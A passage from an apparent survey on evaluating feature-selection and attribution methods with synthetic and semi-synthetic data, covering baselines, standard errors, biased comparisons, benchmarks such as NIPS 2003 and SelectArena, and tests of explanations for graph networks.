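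Researchers can use error curves to judge a feature ranking without knowing which features are relevant. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* describes two. The forward curve plots prediction error as a model is trained on the top feature, then the top two, and so on. The reverse curve does the same starting from the bottom feature and working upwards. If the ranking is good, error falls quickly on the forward curve and stays high on the reverse curve until the features near the top are added.

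The two curves correspond roughly to the two selection problems. In the ranking above, the forward curve would look perfect, because the last two copies add nothing to a model that already has the first. The reverse curve would reveal those copies immediately, because a model trained on the bottom two features would predict better than chance.

Error curves depend on the model as well as the ranking. The study tested this on an artificial dataset with 27 relevant features out of 100, of which 18 were informative only in XOR pairs. Two of four rankings placed the most relevant features near the top, while the other two spread them evenly. Forward curves differed between the good and bad rankings for nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines with a quadratic kernel, but not for naive Bayes, decision trees or random forests. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each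 class, so it can't use an XOR pair even when a ranking puts both features first.

Overschie gives two more reasons to score against the known features when possible. Researchers use different models, so their results are hard to compare. A good model may also ignore the noise columns in a bad selection, which hides the mistake.

### How many features, and what chance would give

Researchers often set how many features every method returns. Using the number of correct features makes precision and recall equal, which makes comparison easy, but it also gives the methods information that users of real data don't have. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) warns against confusing what the person running a simulation knows with the information available to the method.

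The number of features requested can also force errors. In the 20-feature example, method A needs only three features. If the designer asks for five, A may fill the last two places with irrelevant features, which would lower its precision to 0.6 for either problem. If the designer asks an all-relevant method for three features, it may return the three copies and miss both strong features.

Letting each method choose its own number of features avoids this but makes the stopping rule part of the test. Belanche and González used their own cut-off formula to turn Relief's feature weights into a set of selected features, so a low score for Relief could reflect the formula rather than the weights. When a method has no stopping rule, the full precision-recall curve is more informative than the result at one arbitrary cut-off.

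Other methods let the user set a target for the FDR. The knockoff filter of Barber and Candès gives each feature an artificial counterpart, built to have the same correlations with the other features but no effect of its own on the label. It selects only features that score clearly higher than their counterparts. The threshold is calculated from the data to keep the FDR below the target. A test of such a method should check whether its FDR stays below the target and, if so, compare its power with that of other methods that also meet the target.

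Whatever the stopping rule, the designer needs to know how well random selection would score. If m of the p features are correct, a random selection of k features has an expected precision of m/p and an expected recall of k/p. Mori and colleagues planted half the features in both versions of their test, so random selection has an expected precision of 0.5. A precision of 0.6 would be unimpressive there but excellent with five planted features among 100, where random selection has an expected precision of 0.05.

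*Worse than Random* (2026) found that established and recent methods for selecting features without labels did not always beat random selection, on mostly real datasets plus Madelon. *Error curves for evaluating the quality of feature rankings* used the average of 100 random rankings as its baseline. On one gene-expression dataset, features near the bottom of a random forest's ranking mostly predicted better than the same number of random features, so the forest had ranked some relevant features too low.

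### Repeating the test on fresh datasets

A single dataset may happen to suit one method, so the designer should generate many and average the results. If a method finds the complete correct set in a proportion r of n independent datasets, the standard error of that rate is

√(r·(1 − r) / n).

For a recovery rate of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 datasets and 0.09 with 20. An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.72 to 0.88 with 100 datasets and from 0.62 to 0.98 with 20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many datasets.

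The standard error of average precision, recall or any other score is the standard deviation across datasets divided by √n, where n is the number of datasets. A hundred datasets with five planted features each don't provide 500 independent trials, because chance correlations in one dataset affect all its features together.

Belanche and González averaged ten runs for each point in their plots. The ten scores in their naive Bayes experiment have a mean of 0.57 and a standard error of 0.03. If another method's scores varied as much on ten separate samples, the two averages would have to differ by almost 0.09 to be two standard errors apart.

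Morris and colleagues recommend running every method on the same datasets, which makes comparisons more precise. Suppose method C recovers the correct set in 80 of 100 datasets and method D in 75. If the methods ran on separate datasets, the difference of 0.05 in their success rates would have a standard error of 0.059. If they ran on the same datasets, and only C succeeded in seven and only D in two, the standard error would be 0.030, because the datasets on which both succeed or both fail would no longer add noise to the comparison.

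Each repetition should use a new dataset drawn from the generator. On real data, researchers have to resample the rows they have, but the resampled tables share rows and therefore accidental correlations. Rerunning a method with new random seeds on one dataset measures only the randomness in the method. Cherpitel and colleagues ran their final comparison with 30 seeds on five synthetic datasets, so their evidence about how the methods would perform on other datasets comes mainly from five cases.

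Published studies rarely report this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Of these, 93 did not mention the standard errors of their performance estimates, and only four gave any reason for their number of repetitions.

### How a comparison can favour one method

More repetitions reduce random error but don't correct a biased design. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster warned in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) that articles introducing a new method often exaggerate its superiority. They called for reasonably neutral researchers to compare methods in articles written mainly for that purpose.

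Researchers who design the data used to test their own method can favour it without meaning to, because they naturally think of the situations it was built for. For example, an earlier study found that best subset selection, which looks for the best-fitting set of features of each size, consistently predicted better than the lasso and forward selection. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 2017) found that best subset selection generally did better than the lasso when the signal-to-noise ratio was high, and worse when it was low. A simplified relaxed lasso performed best overall, doing about as well as the better of the two in each case.

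One check is to test each of two methods on the design used in the other's paper. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) did this for pairs of methods that had each been reported to perform well, after reproducing both original evaluations. Feature-selection researchers could easily do the same, since swapping data generators takes little more than sharing code.

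Unequal tuning is another source of bias. Authors know their own method best and may tune it carefully while leaving competitors at their default settings. Synthetic data also make it tempting to pick the settings that recover the most planted features, which no user of real data could do. A fair test gives every method the same tuning budget and uses only the training data for tuning. If the designer does use the planted features to tune, this should be done on separate datasets and for every method.

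### The made-up method that won

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much better a researcher can make a method look by changing the settings after seeing the results. They invented a prediction method called AINET, a version of the elastic net that uses a random forest's importance scores to decide how heavily to penalize each feature. They expected no advantage from it, although the idea sounds reasonable. In a preregistered comparison across 128 combinations of settings, AINET predicted almost exactly as well as the ordinary elastic net.

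Then they changed the study in three steps:

1. They altered the generator so that few features mattered and one effect was nonlinear. AINET now beat logistic regression in some settings with few cases of the predicted event per feature.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison, since AINET still hardly improved on it.
3. They reported only the settings with few events per feature, where AINET looked best.

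The researchers could defend every step by saying that the elastic net was unnecessary because the remaining competitors already covered simple and flexible methods, and that the selected settings showed AINET was "designed for high-dimensional data". A reader of the final version could not have known about the discarded results.

The demonstration shows that such a result is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do this on purpose. The demonstration concerned prediction, but every step has a counterpart in feature selection. A researcher could add XOR datasets until a new method wins, drop the strongest competitor, or switch from precision to recall.

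Reporting only the best of several random seeds inflates a method's score more when each seed has fewer datasets. If a method's true recovery rate is 0.8 and a researcher tries ten seeds with 20 datasets each, the highest observed rate will be about 0.93 on average. With 100 datasets per seed, it will be about 0.86.

### Planning the comparison in advance

Morris and colleagues proposed a planning scheme called ADEMP, after its five elements: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity a method tries to estimate. For feature selection, the corresponding target is the correct set of features. The scheme is still used, for example in *Tidy simulation* (2025). A plan for the 20-feature example might look like this.

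| Element | Decision |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out which of two methods better solves the all-relevant problem when rows are scarce |
| Data-generating mechanisms | The 20 features above, with 50, 100 or 200 rows and 10% or 30% of labels flipped, in all six combinations |
| Target | The set of five relevant features |
| Methods | Both methods, tuned by the same rule on the training data, plus random selection |
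| Performance measures | Precision, recall and the rate of complete recovery, with standard errors, over 400 datasets per combination |

With 400 datasets, the standard error of a recovery rate is at most 0.025. The researcher should also plan how to count runs in which a method crashes or returns nothing. If the researcher leaves those runs out, a method that fails on the hardest datasets can have the best average.

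Writing the plan before the main run leaves researchers less room to make adjustments later. Kuok and colleagues did this by fixing CRAFT-GBM's datasets in advance. Pawel and colleagues recommend publishing the plan with a time stamp. A small pilot run can expose practical problems first, and researchers can still change the plan afterwards if they record when and why.

Registration can't stop someone from running the study until the results look good and only then registering the plan. Blinding is a useful addition. The analyst can work with shuffled method names until the analysis is finished, or one research group can generate the data while another analyses it. In a feature-selection test, the second group would choose its settings and submit its selections without knowing which features the first group had planted.

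## What results on synthetic data say about real data

A fair comparison shows which method does better on synthetic data from one generator, but most people who select features work with real data. How much they can learn from the comparison depends partly on whether the method succeeded or failed.

A method's failure on synthetic data is better evidence of how it will perform on real data than its success is. A correlation filter that misses X3 in Friedman's function because the effect of X3 is symmetrical will also miss any real feature with the same symmetrical effect. But if a method finds all five planted features among 100 columns, using 1,000 rows of independent, normally distributed values, the result shows that it works under those conditions but not which of them it needed. The method may therefore do worse on real data that doesn't meet them all.

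A method that clearly fails on synthetic data may still do well on a particular real dataset, because the real data may not have the property that caused the failure. Madelon was designed to test selection when no feature is informative by itself, which is the worst case for a filter that scores features separately. Yet in the contest that included Madelon and four real datasets, several high-ranking entrants used only filters, some as simple as a correlation coefficient.

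### What generators usually leave out

In most generators, everything except random noise that affects the label is a column. Real tables often lack the most important causes. A hospital table may have no column for how ill a patient is, only blood pressure, temperature and other measurements that illness affects. Like the noisy readings of a hidden variable described earlier, these measurements can all be strongly relevant even though none of them causes the label.

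Real tables also have missing values, and whether a value is missing can be informative. Doctors order some tests only when they suspect a disease, so the absence of a result may predict the diagnosis better than the result itself would. If a generator fills every cell or deletes values at random, its data cannot be used to test how a method handles informative missing values.

Mixed data types matter because some methods favour certain kinds of column. Ordinary decision trees choose the feature and the split point in a single search, so a column with many distinct values has more chances to look useful by luck. This bias would not show up in a table of standard normal columns. One of the synthetic designs in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by including 50 noise columns with 500 levels each.

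The distribution of real data can also shift between selecting features and using them. A hospital may select features on last year's patients and use them on next year's, after a change of equipment or admission policy. Synthetic generators normally draw training and test rows from the same distribution, and most real-data benchmarks effectively do the same by splitting one table at random.

Finally, synthetic designs often omit large numbers of weak effects. At least fifteen of the sixteen synthetic designs in the study by Milletich and colleagues have only five or ten informative features. To see why this matters, suppose we have 1,000 rows and 1,000 independent features that together explain half the variance of a numerical label.

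| Relevant features | Correlation of each with the label | Largest chance correlation among the other features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | about 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.07 | about 0.11 |

A simple filter finds all the relevant features when there are five, but when the same total information is spread over 100, a typical relevant feature ranks below the noise columns that score highest by chance. Results with five relevant features are therefore a poor guide to results with 100.

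### Designs between synthetic and real

Researchers can keep part of the data real and control the rest. What they know for certain depends on which part they control.

| Design | What the researcher knows | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Noise features inserted into a real table | The inserted columns are irrelevant | Knowing which original columns matter |
| Real features with a simulated label | The formula for the label | The real relationship between features and label |
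| Plasmode simulation, which also resamples the rows | The formula for the label | The same, and any case that the original rows don't contain |
| Knockoffs inserted into a real table | The knockoffs add no information once the originals are known | Knowing which original columns matter |

Researchers can add noise features, often called probes, to a real dataset and count how many a method wrongly selects. They still cannot calculate recall, because they do not know how many of the original features are relevant. They also cannot detect when the method selects an irrelevant original feature.

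A simulated label gives a fuller answer list. The researcher takes real features, with their irregular distributions and correlations, and computes a new label from a few of them. Features outside the formula cannot be strongly relevant, because they add no information once the features in the formula are known. Many will be weakly relevant, though, because real features tend to correlate. The features in the formula are therefore a reasonable answer list for the minimal-optimal problem, as long as no other features can replace them, but a poor one for the all-relevant problem.

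### Plasmode simulation

To repeat such a test, the researcher needs many datasets. Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Draw rows at random from a real dataset, keeping each row's feature values together.
2. Choose a model that turns features into labels, such as logistic regression.
3. Choose the size of each feature's effect, by hand, from the literature, or by fitting the model to the original data.
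4. Generate new labels for the drawn rows.

With this approach, nobody has to model how the features depend on one another. Such modeling is especially hard with thousands of columns, where designers of fully artificial data often resort to assuming independence or a normal distribution.

Steps 2 and 3 can determine which method performs best. Schreck and colleagues warn that the method closest to the chosen label model has an advantage, and that effects estimated by a sparse method favour sparse methods. In feature selection this can become circular. If a researcher fits a lasso to the original data and generates labels from its coefficients, the planted features are the ones the lasso selected.

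The resampling can also make methods that memorize rows look better than they are. A researcher who draws as many rows as the original table has, with replacement, gets many rows more than once. If 80% of the drawn rows then go into the training set, about 55% of the test rows also appear there with identical feature values. Drawing a smaller sample without replacement avoids the duplicates, but researchers seem to choose the sample size rather freely. Schreck and colleagues found four studies that drew 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000 rows from the same dataset of 49,653, with no justification.

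When the original table has few rows and many columns, every dataset resampled from it also inherits the same chance correlations. In a table of 100 rows and 10,000 independent features, the largest of the 50 million correlations between features is typically about 0.5. Drawing a thousand plasmode datasets from that table does not average this correlation away, so the standard errors discussed in the last section would understate the uncertainty in results on new data.

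If a column, such as a precise blood measurement, has a different value in every row, each value identifies its row and so determines all the row's other features. Under a literal reading of the definitions of relevance, that column alone would be a complete answer for the resampled data. The answer list therefore has to refer to the population the rows were drawn from, whose distribution the researcher does not know.

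Plasmodes come mostly from medical statistics, where researchers have also raised doubts about them. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) compared two popular types of plasmode used to test estimates of treatment effects. It found pitfalls that persisted with large samples and even with data from a randomized trial.

Researchers can sometimes create the known truth physically, in a laboratory. In a spike-in experiment, they randomly assign samples from one population to two groups and add a known amount of a gene's transcript to one group. The measurements are real, and random assignment ensures that no other gene is individually associated with the group, except by chance. Schreck and colleagues note that the main drawbacks are cost, time and the need for a laboratory.

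### Knockoffs as inserted features

The knockoffs of Barber and Candès, which the last section described as a way of controlling the false discovery rate, are also inserted features, and they make a harder test than columns of random numbers. Suppose X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.7 and the label depends only on X2. A column of random numbers is unrelated to both, but a knockoff of X1 also has a correlation of 0.7 with X2, so it correlates with the label exactly as X1 does.

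This makes the knockoff weakly relevant, so a method for the all-relevant problem is right to select it, but selecting it is a mistake in the minimal-optimal problem. X1 and its knockoff are equally unnecessary once X2 is known, so a method with no built-in preference between them will select them equally often. The number of selected knockoffs therefore indicates how many unnecessary originals the method selected. Random columns can't provide this estimate because they are much easier to reject than X1.

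To build knockoffs, the designer has to know or model how all the features depend on one another, whereas plasmode simulation does not require this. If the model is wrong, the knockoffs may differ detectably from the original features, and a method could exploit that difference without using the label.

### The NIPS 2003 challenge

The best-known early test with inserted noise columns was a contest at the 2003 NIPS machine-learning conference. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues report in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that 78 research groups competed over 13 weeks on five two-class problems. The organizers hid where the data came from and which columns were noise.

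| Dataset | Task | Features | Inserted noise | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Cancer detection from mass spectra | 10,000 | 30% | 100 |
| Dexter | Text classification | 20,000 | 50% | 300 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 |
| Gisette | Telling handwritten 4s from 9s | 5,000 | 50% | 6,000 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 |

The organizers' paper gives the share of noise features in Gisette as 30%. The 50% used here comes from Guyon (2003), *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, which describes 2,500 noise columns out of 5,000. The 50% figure also fits the results better, since one entry used 96.8% of the features on average and 56.7% of those were noise, which would be impossible if the share were 30%.

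Madelon is the only one of the five datasets with a complete list of which columns are relevant. Besides the 20 relevant columns described earlier, it has 480 noise columns, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository (2008). In the real datasets, the organizers tried to make the noise look like the other columns. For Gisette, Guyon took real features, which were products of pairs of pixels, and shuffled each one's values across the images, which preserves each column's distribution but destroys its correlations with the rest. For Arcene, noise replaced 2,500 columns from the part of the spectrum least useful to a linear classifier, and another 500 noise columns were permuted copies of real ones.

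The scoring put accuracy first. The number of features counted only if two entries had no significant difference in error, and the share of noise was the last tie-breaker. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won with an average error of 6.84%. Their entry used 80.3% of the features, and 47.8% of those were noise, not much less than the 55% they would have had by keeping every feature. Another entry by Neal used 4.7% of the features, only 2.9% of them noise, and had an error of 8.20%.

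These figures show that a method can predict excellently while keeping a great deal of noise. Guyon and colleagues concluded that eliminating meaningless features was not critical for good classification. The figures don't mean that the winners' method mistook noise for signal. On some datasets the winners used principal component analysis, which compresses all the columns into a few hundred combinations, so every column counted as used.

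### Three kinds of added feature

Twenty years later, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, argued that random columns are too easy to reject and rare in practice. They took 12 datasets and added three kinds of feature in separate experiments:

- **Random noise**, drawn from a normal distribution.
- **Corrupted copies**, each an equal mixture of an original feature and noise.
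- **Products** of two original features, like those that analysts often create by hand.

Each method selected as many features as the original table had, and the researchers trained neural networks on those features. Precision and recall make sense only for the added random noise, because an added copy or product may be worth keeping, so they scored prediction instead. The table shows average ranks among ten options (lower is better) when half the columns had been added and the predictor was a standard neural network.

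| Selection method | Random noise | Corrupted copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-test | 2.66 | 7.33 | 6.58 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| XGBoost | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
| No selection | 8.08 | 8.00 | 4.50 |

The F-test scores each feature separately, by how clearly its average differs between classes or, when the label is numerical, by how well a straight line relates the two. XGBoost builds gradient-boosted trees. Deep Lasso, the researchers' own method, trains a neural network with a penalty on its sensitivity to each input.

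The F-test was among the best methods against random noise, close to the worst against corrupted copies, and worse than no selection at all against products. It probably did badly on corrupted copies because it ignores redundancy. A corrupted copy has a correlation of about 0.71 with its original. If the original's correlation with the label is 0.6, the copy's is about 0.42, which ranks it above a different original with a correlation of 0.3. The F-test then keeps the copy, which is nearly useless alongside its original, and drops a feature that might have added new information.

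### SelectArena

In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison. They reviewed 296 feature-selection methods and chose 15, including random selection. They also narrowed 368 candidate datasets to 71 that come from real-world sources, have at least ten features and are suitable for random splitting.

For prediction, each method had to return a fixed number of features. In tables with up to 100 columns, the five numbers tested ranged from one-sixth to five-sixths of the columns. In wider tables, they were smaller fractions. The researchers trained five models on each selection: a linear model, a random forest, LightGBM (another program for gradient-boosted trees), a neural network called RealMLP, and TabICLv2, a network pretrained for use on new tables. With three random seeds, that made 79,875 runs.

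They also measured running time, stability and what they call validity. Stability is how similar a method's selections are across 25 resampled versions of a dataset. To measure validity, they added Gaussian noise features, numbering 50%, 75% or 100% of the original features, and recorded the share of selected features that were original. Random selection would score about 67%, 57% and 50%, respectively.

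The top four methods for prediction were the two tree-based ones (random-forest importance and a single decision tree), mutual information and the F-test. The choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of model. For any one selection method, the improvement over random selection differed by at most 5.4 percentage points between models, while under TabICLv2 it differed by 15.8 points between selection methods.

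Methods that search through subsets, such as forward selection and backward elimination, were slow and predicted poorly. The poor predictions were partly due to the one-hour limit. When a method ran out of time, the program randomly added features, or removed them for backward methods, until the selection reached the required size. This happened in up to 47% of runs for backward elimination.

At the 50% noise level, the F-test and filters based on information theory had the highest validity. The F-test was also among the most stable methods, and Schäfer and colleagues recommend it as the best choice for interpretation.

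### Does the F-test find the features that matter?

The validity result is weaker evidence for that recommendation than it appears, because the added noise is independent of the label and every other feature. Schäfer and colleagues list this among the limitations.

Independent noise is especially easy to reject for a method that tests features one at a time. With 10,000 rows, a feature whose correlation with a numerical label is only 0.05 has an F statistic of about 25, while the largest value among 20 noise columns is typically about 4.5. An original feature with almost any individual association with the label will therefore rank above the noise, even if it adds nothing to the other features.

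Noise of this kind can be recognizable even without the label. The Laplacian score, which in its usual form ignores the label, favours features whose values are similar in neighbouring rows, a pattern that correlated original features tend to have and independent noise tends to lack. In SelectArena, the Laplacian score was among the leaders for validity, but the features it selected gave worse predictions than randomly selected ones. By the test for label-blind baselines described earlier, the data therefore contain a clue to which features are noise.

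The measure also counts every original feature as informative, so it can penalize a method for a correct selection. Suppose a table has 20 original features: four that together contain all the information about the label, 12 copies of those four, and four irrelevant ones. The researcher adds ten noise columns and has the method select ten features.

| Method | Expected selection | Validity |
|---|---|---|
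| One-at-a-time test | Ten relevant features, mostly duplicates | 100% |
| Random selection | 6.7 originals, 3.3 noise columns | 67% |
| Method that avoids duplicates | The four needed, then 1.7 irrelevant originals and 4.3 noise columns | 57% |

The last method solves the minimal-optimal problem with its first four choices. It must then choose six more features to fill the budget, and because it avoids copies, only irrelevant originals and noise are left. In SelectArena, MarkovBlanket, a method that removes redundant features, scored below random selection, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest redundancy as a possible reason.

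The results of Cherepanova and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. The F-test lost its advantage when the added columns were related to the originals, although the two studies are not directly comparable because this one measured prediction rather than noise rejection.

SelectArena establishes that the F-test is good at discarding columns unrelated to anything else in the table. The F-test can rank original columns above noise only if those columns are individually associated with the label, so pure interactions like XOR are probably not the main kind of signal in these 71 tables. For interpretation, a user also needs to know which features are redundant and which matter only in combination, and SelectArena's test measures neither. Shuffling the rows of a whole block of original columns together, as described earlier, would make the test harder by giving the noise realistic correlations.

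### Do the rankings agree?

Running the same methods on synthetic and real data directly tests whether synthetic results predict real performance. Milletich and colleagues did this for conditional inference forests (CIF). A conditional inference tree first tests which feature is associated with the label, then looks for a split point only in that feature, which reduces the bias towards features with many distinct values.

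One study compared CIF with other feature-selection methods in two ways. On real data, it trained simple predictors on each method's top 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 features. On 16 synthetic datasets, it counted how many of the top features were planted.

| Measure | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on real data | 4th of 17 | 3rd of 18 |
| Share of planted features near the top | 8th of 17 | 10th of 18 |
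| Planted feature in first place | 12th of 17 | 15th of 18 |
| Share of planted or redundant features, one dataset for each task | 5th of 17 | Joint 2nd of 18 |

CIF looks like one of the best methods in the first row but mediocre in the second and third. Because the study reports synthetic ranks only for CIF, we cannot tell how much the overall ranking of methods changed.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A redundant feature is nearly as useful for prediction as a planted one, but it counts as a mistake in the second and third rows. When redundant features also counted as correct, CIF's rank was close to its rank on real data, although this comparison used only one synthetic dataset per task.

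Another part probably comes from the small number of planted features. Forests usually consider a random subset of columns at each split, and a common subset size is the square root of the number of columns, or about 32 for 1,000 columns. A subset of that size includes at least one of two planted features only about 6% of the time, but it would almost always include a relevant column if 200 were relevant. In a simulation by Milletich and colleagues with two informative features among 1,000, CIF used an informative feature in only 9% of its splits, but in all of them when every split could consider every column. A forest can therefore look worse on sparse synthetic data than on a real table in which many columns carry some signal.

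The researchers also chose each method's settings separately for real and synthetic data, and for the synthetic data they used those that recovered the most planted features. The datasets they treated as real include Madelon, which is artificial, and Arcene and Gisette, which contain inserted noise.

Neural networks are a weaker example of disagreement between synthetic and real data. They mostly did worse than random forests on the synthetic data of Passemiers and colleagues. On the real datasets of Cherepanova and colleagues, Deep Lasso, a neural network method, did better than random forests when the added features were corrupted copies or products of the original ones. But the two studies used different networks, and several of the real datasets had tens or hundreds of thousands of rows, compared with 1,000 in the synthetic test.

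To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the score, researchers would have to measure predictive performance on the synthetic datasets too, keep each method's settings the same, and publish the rank of every method. If the ranking still differed between synthetic and real data, the data would be the cause, and varying one property of the generator at a time could show which one mattered.

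## Testing explanation methods: does the model use the planted features?

Researchers also use planted data to test attribution methods, which score each feature for its part in a model's prediction. Three kinds are common:

- **Gradient methods**, such as saliency maps, measure the output's sensitivity to small changes in each feature.
- **LIME** makes altered versions of a row, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's weights are the scores.
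- **SHAP** divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average effect over every order in which the features could be revealed.

In the usual test, researchers plant features in a dataset, train a model on it, and check whether the attribution method gives those features the highest scores. This test checks the method against the data, although the method is supposed to describe the model. If other features score higher, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that learned something else.

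| Model relies on | Explanation | Test result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | Accurate | Pass | Yes |
| Planted features | Inaccurate | Fail | Yes |
| Other features | Accurate | Fail | No |
| Other features | Inaccurate, but lists the planted features | Pass | No |

### Two identical planted features

Suppose a designer plants two identical columns, X1 and X2, and the label equals their common value. Three linear models put weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on the two columns. They make the same prediction for every row, so measuring accuracy cannot distinguish them. The planted answer, "both features", correctly answers the all-relevant problem, but it accurately describes only the model with weights (0.5, 0.5).

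The table shows the scores for a row in which both features equal 2, compared with an average of 0. The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in features not yet revealed. One redraws them independently, and the other infers them from the features already revealed.

| Model's weights | Gradient | SHAP, redrawing | SHAP, inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
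| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The inferring version gives both features the same score for every model, because it can infer each column from the other. It therefore passes the test for all three models. The gradient and the redrawing version follow the weights exactly, but they are penalized on two of the three models for missing a planted feature. A researcher who wants to know how the model works would choose the wrong method based on this test, although some users want an explanation that is true to the data, as Chen and colleagues argued.

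The designer cannot predict which of these models training will produce. With identical columns, ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays constant. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and a different random seed gives a different split. Ridge regression always splits the weight equally. The lasso penalizes all splits without negative weights equally, so the result depends on the software.

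### The range of weights that good models allow

For linear models, we can calculate how much equally good models differ. FRI, the feature-selection method of Pfannschmidt and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. It trains a linear classifier with a penalty on the total absolute weight, and records that total and the training loss.
2. It considers all linear classifiers that have no more training loss and no more total weight, apart from a 0.1% tolerance on the weight for rounding errors.
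3. For each feature, it finds the smallest and largest absolute weight that any of these classifiers gives it.

With the two identical columns, the three models above all have a total absolute weight of 1. If models are limited to that total, the interval for each feature's weight runs from 0 to 1. Without the limit, weights of 3 and −2 would also give the same predictions, and the intervals would have no upper end.

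In Pfannschmidt and colleagues' eight-feature example, the three interchangeable features had identical intervals. When the researchers fixed one of them at its minimum, the intervals of the other two stayed the same, because either could still replace the other. When they fixed it at its maximum, the other two had no weight left.

They found a similar relationship in real data from prenatal examinations. The fetus's age and its length on ultrasound both appeared weakly relevant. Length became strongly relevant when they fixed the weight on age at its minimum.

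These intervals can reveal some wrong explanations. If every good linear model gives a feature a weight of at least 0.2, an explanation that gives it zero is wrong for all of them. But a score inside the interval may still be wrong for a particular model. The intervals are mainly useful here for checking the answer list. If a planted feature's interval starts at zero, a model can be good without using it, so a test should not require every explanation to include it.

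### The blame problem

When an explanation scores badly, it can be unclear whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) named this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. He divides evaluation methods into five groups and argues that four of them, including tests on planted data, have this problem. Methods in the fifth group explain a model simple enough to read, such as a linear regression, and compare the explanation's feature scores with the model's actual weights.

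Tests that don't need a list of correct features also have this problem. In one popular test, the tester blanks out the highest-scoring features and checks whether the prediction changes. In Akhavan Rahnama's example, LIME gives high scores to the body of a bird in a photograph. The tester blanks out the body, the network still predicts a bird, and the tester concludes that LIME's explanation is wrong. But the network was probably never trained on photographs with a blank patch in the middle, so its output on the altered photograph may be weak evidence of how it classified the original.

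Some of these measures are also easy to game. Average Drop keeps only the highlighted part of an image and measures how much the model's confidence falls. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that highlighting the entire image gets the best possible score.

### What graph networks learned instead

The best-documented mismatches come from graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs (such as molecules) or individual nodes by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. To test explanations, researchers often attach a small shape to a random graph, make the label depend on the shape, and check whether the explanation highlights it.

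Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, listed several ways in which this test can go wrong. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarizes them as follows:

- **Default class.** A network can learn to recognize shape B and answer "A" whenever B is absent. It never looks for shape A, so no accurate explanation will highlight it.
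- **Redundant evidence.** If part of a shape is enough to identify it, the network may use only that part.
- **Trivial answers.** A simple rule such as "highlight the nearest nodes" may find the planted shape without looking at the network at all.
- **Weak or unsuitable networks.** A network that predicts badly may not have learned the shape, and some designs force a network to process other parts of the graph too.

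Trivial answers make bad explanations pass, while the other three can make good ones fail. Chaszczewicz reports a later comparison in which simple baselines, such as ranking nodes by PageRank, almost always beat specialized explanation methods on the early synthetic datasets. PageRank depends only on the graph, so it would give the same answer for an untrained network. Any test of explanations should therefore include baselines that ignore the model, like the label-blind baselines for feature selection.

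In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) observed two of these problems directly. They trained graph networks, then replaced the internal components with small decision trees that a person can read. One dataset's task was to distinguish graphs containing a five-node "house" from graphs containing a five-node cycle. The final tree had learned nothing about cycles and predicted "cycle" whenever fewer than five nodes belonged to a house.

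On another dataset, the task was to find the nodes of cycles attached to a binary tree. Apart from the root, only cycle nodes had exactly two neighbours, so the model picked out nodes that were next to a node with exactly two neighbours. It decided after two rounds of message passing, too early for any node to have received information from the whole cycle. An explanation that highlighted the whole cycle would match the planted answer but misdescribe the model. Accuracy was about 100% on both datasets.

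The house-or-cycle data contain another shortcut. The house has one more edge than the cycle, which raises the average number of neighbours per node from 2 to 2.08 in a 25-node graph. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by counting edges. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of network on these data, and all three reached 100% test accuracy. The researchers scored each explanation twice, once against the planted shape and once against the nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

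| Network | Explanation method | Planted shape | Nodes with many neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GC | CAM | 0.84 | 0.97 |

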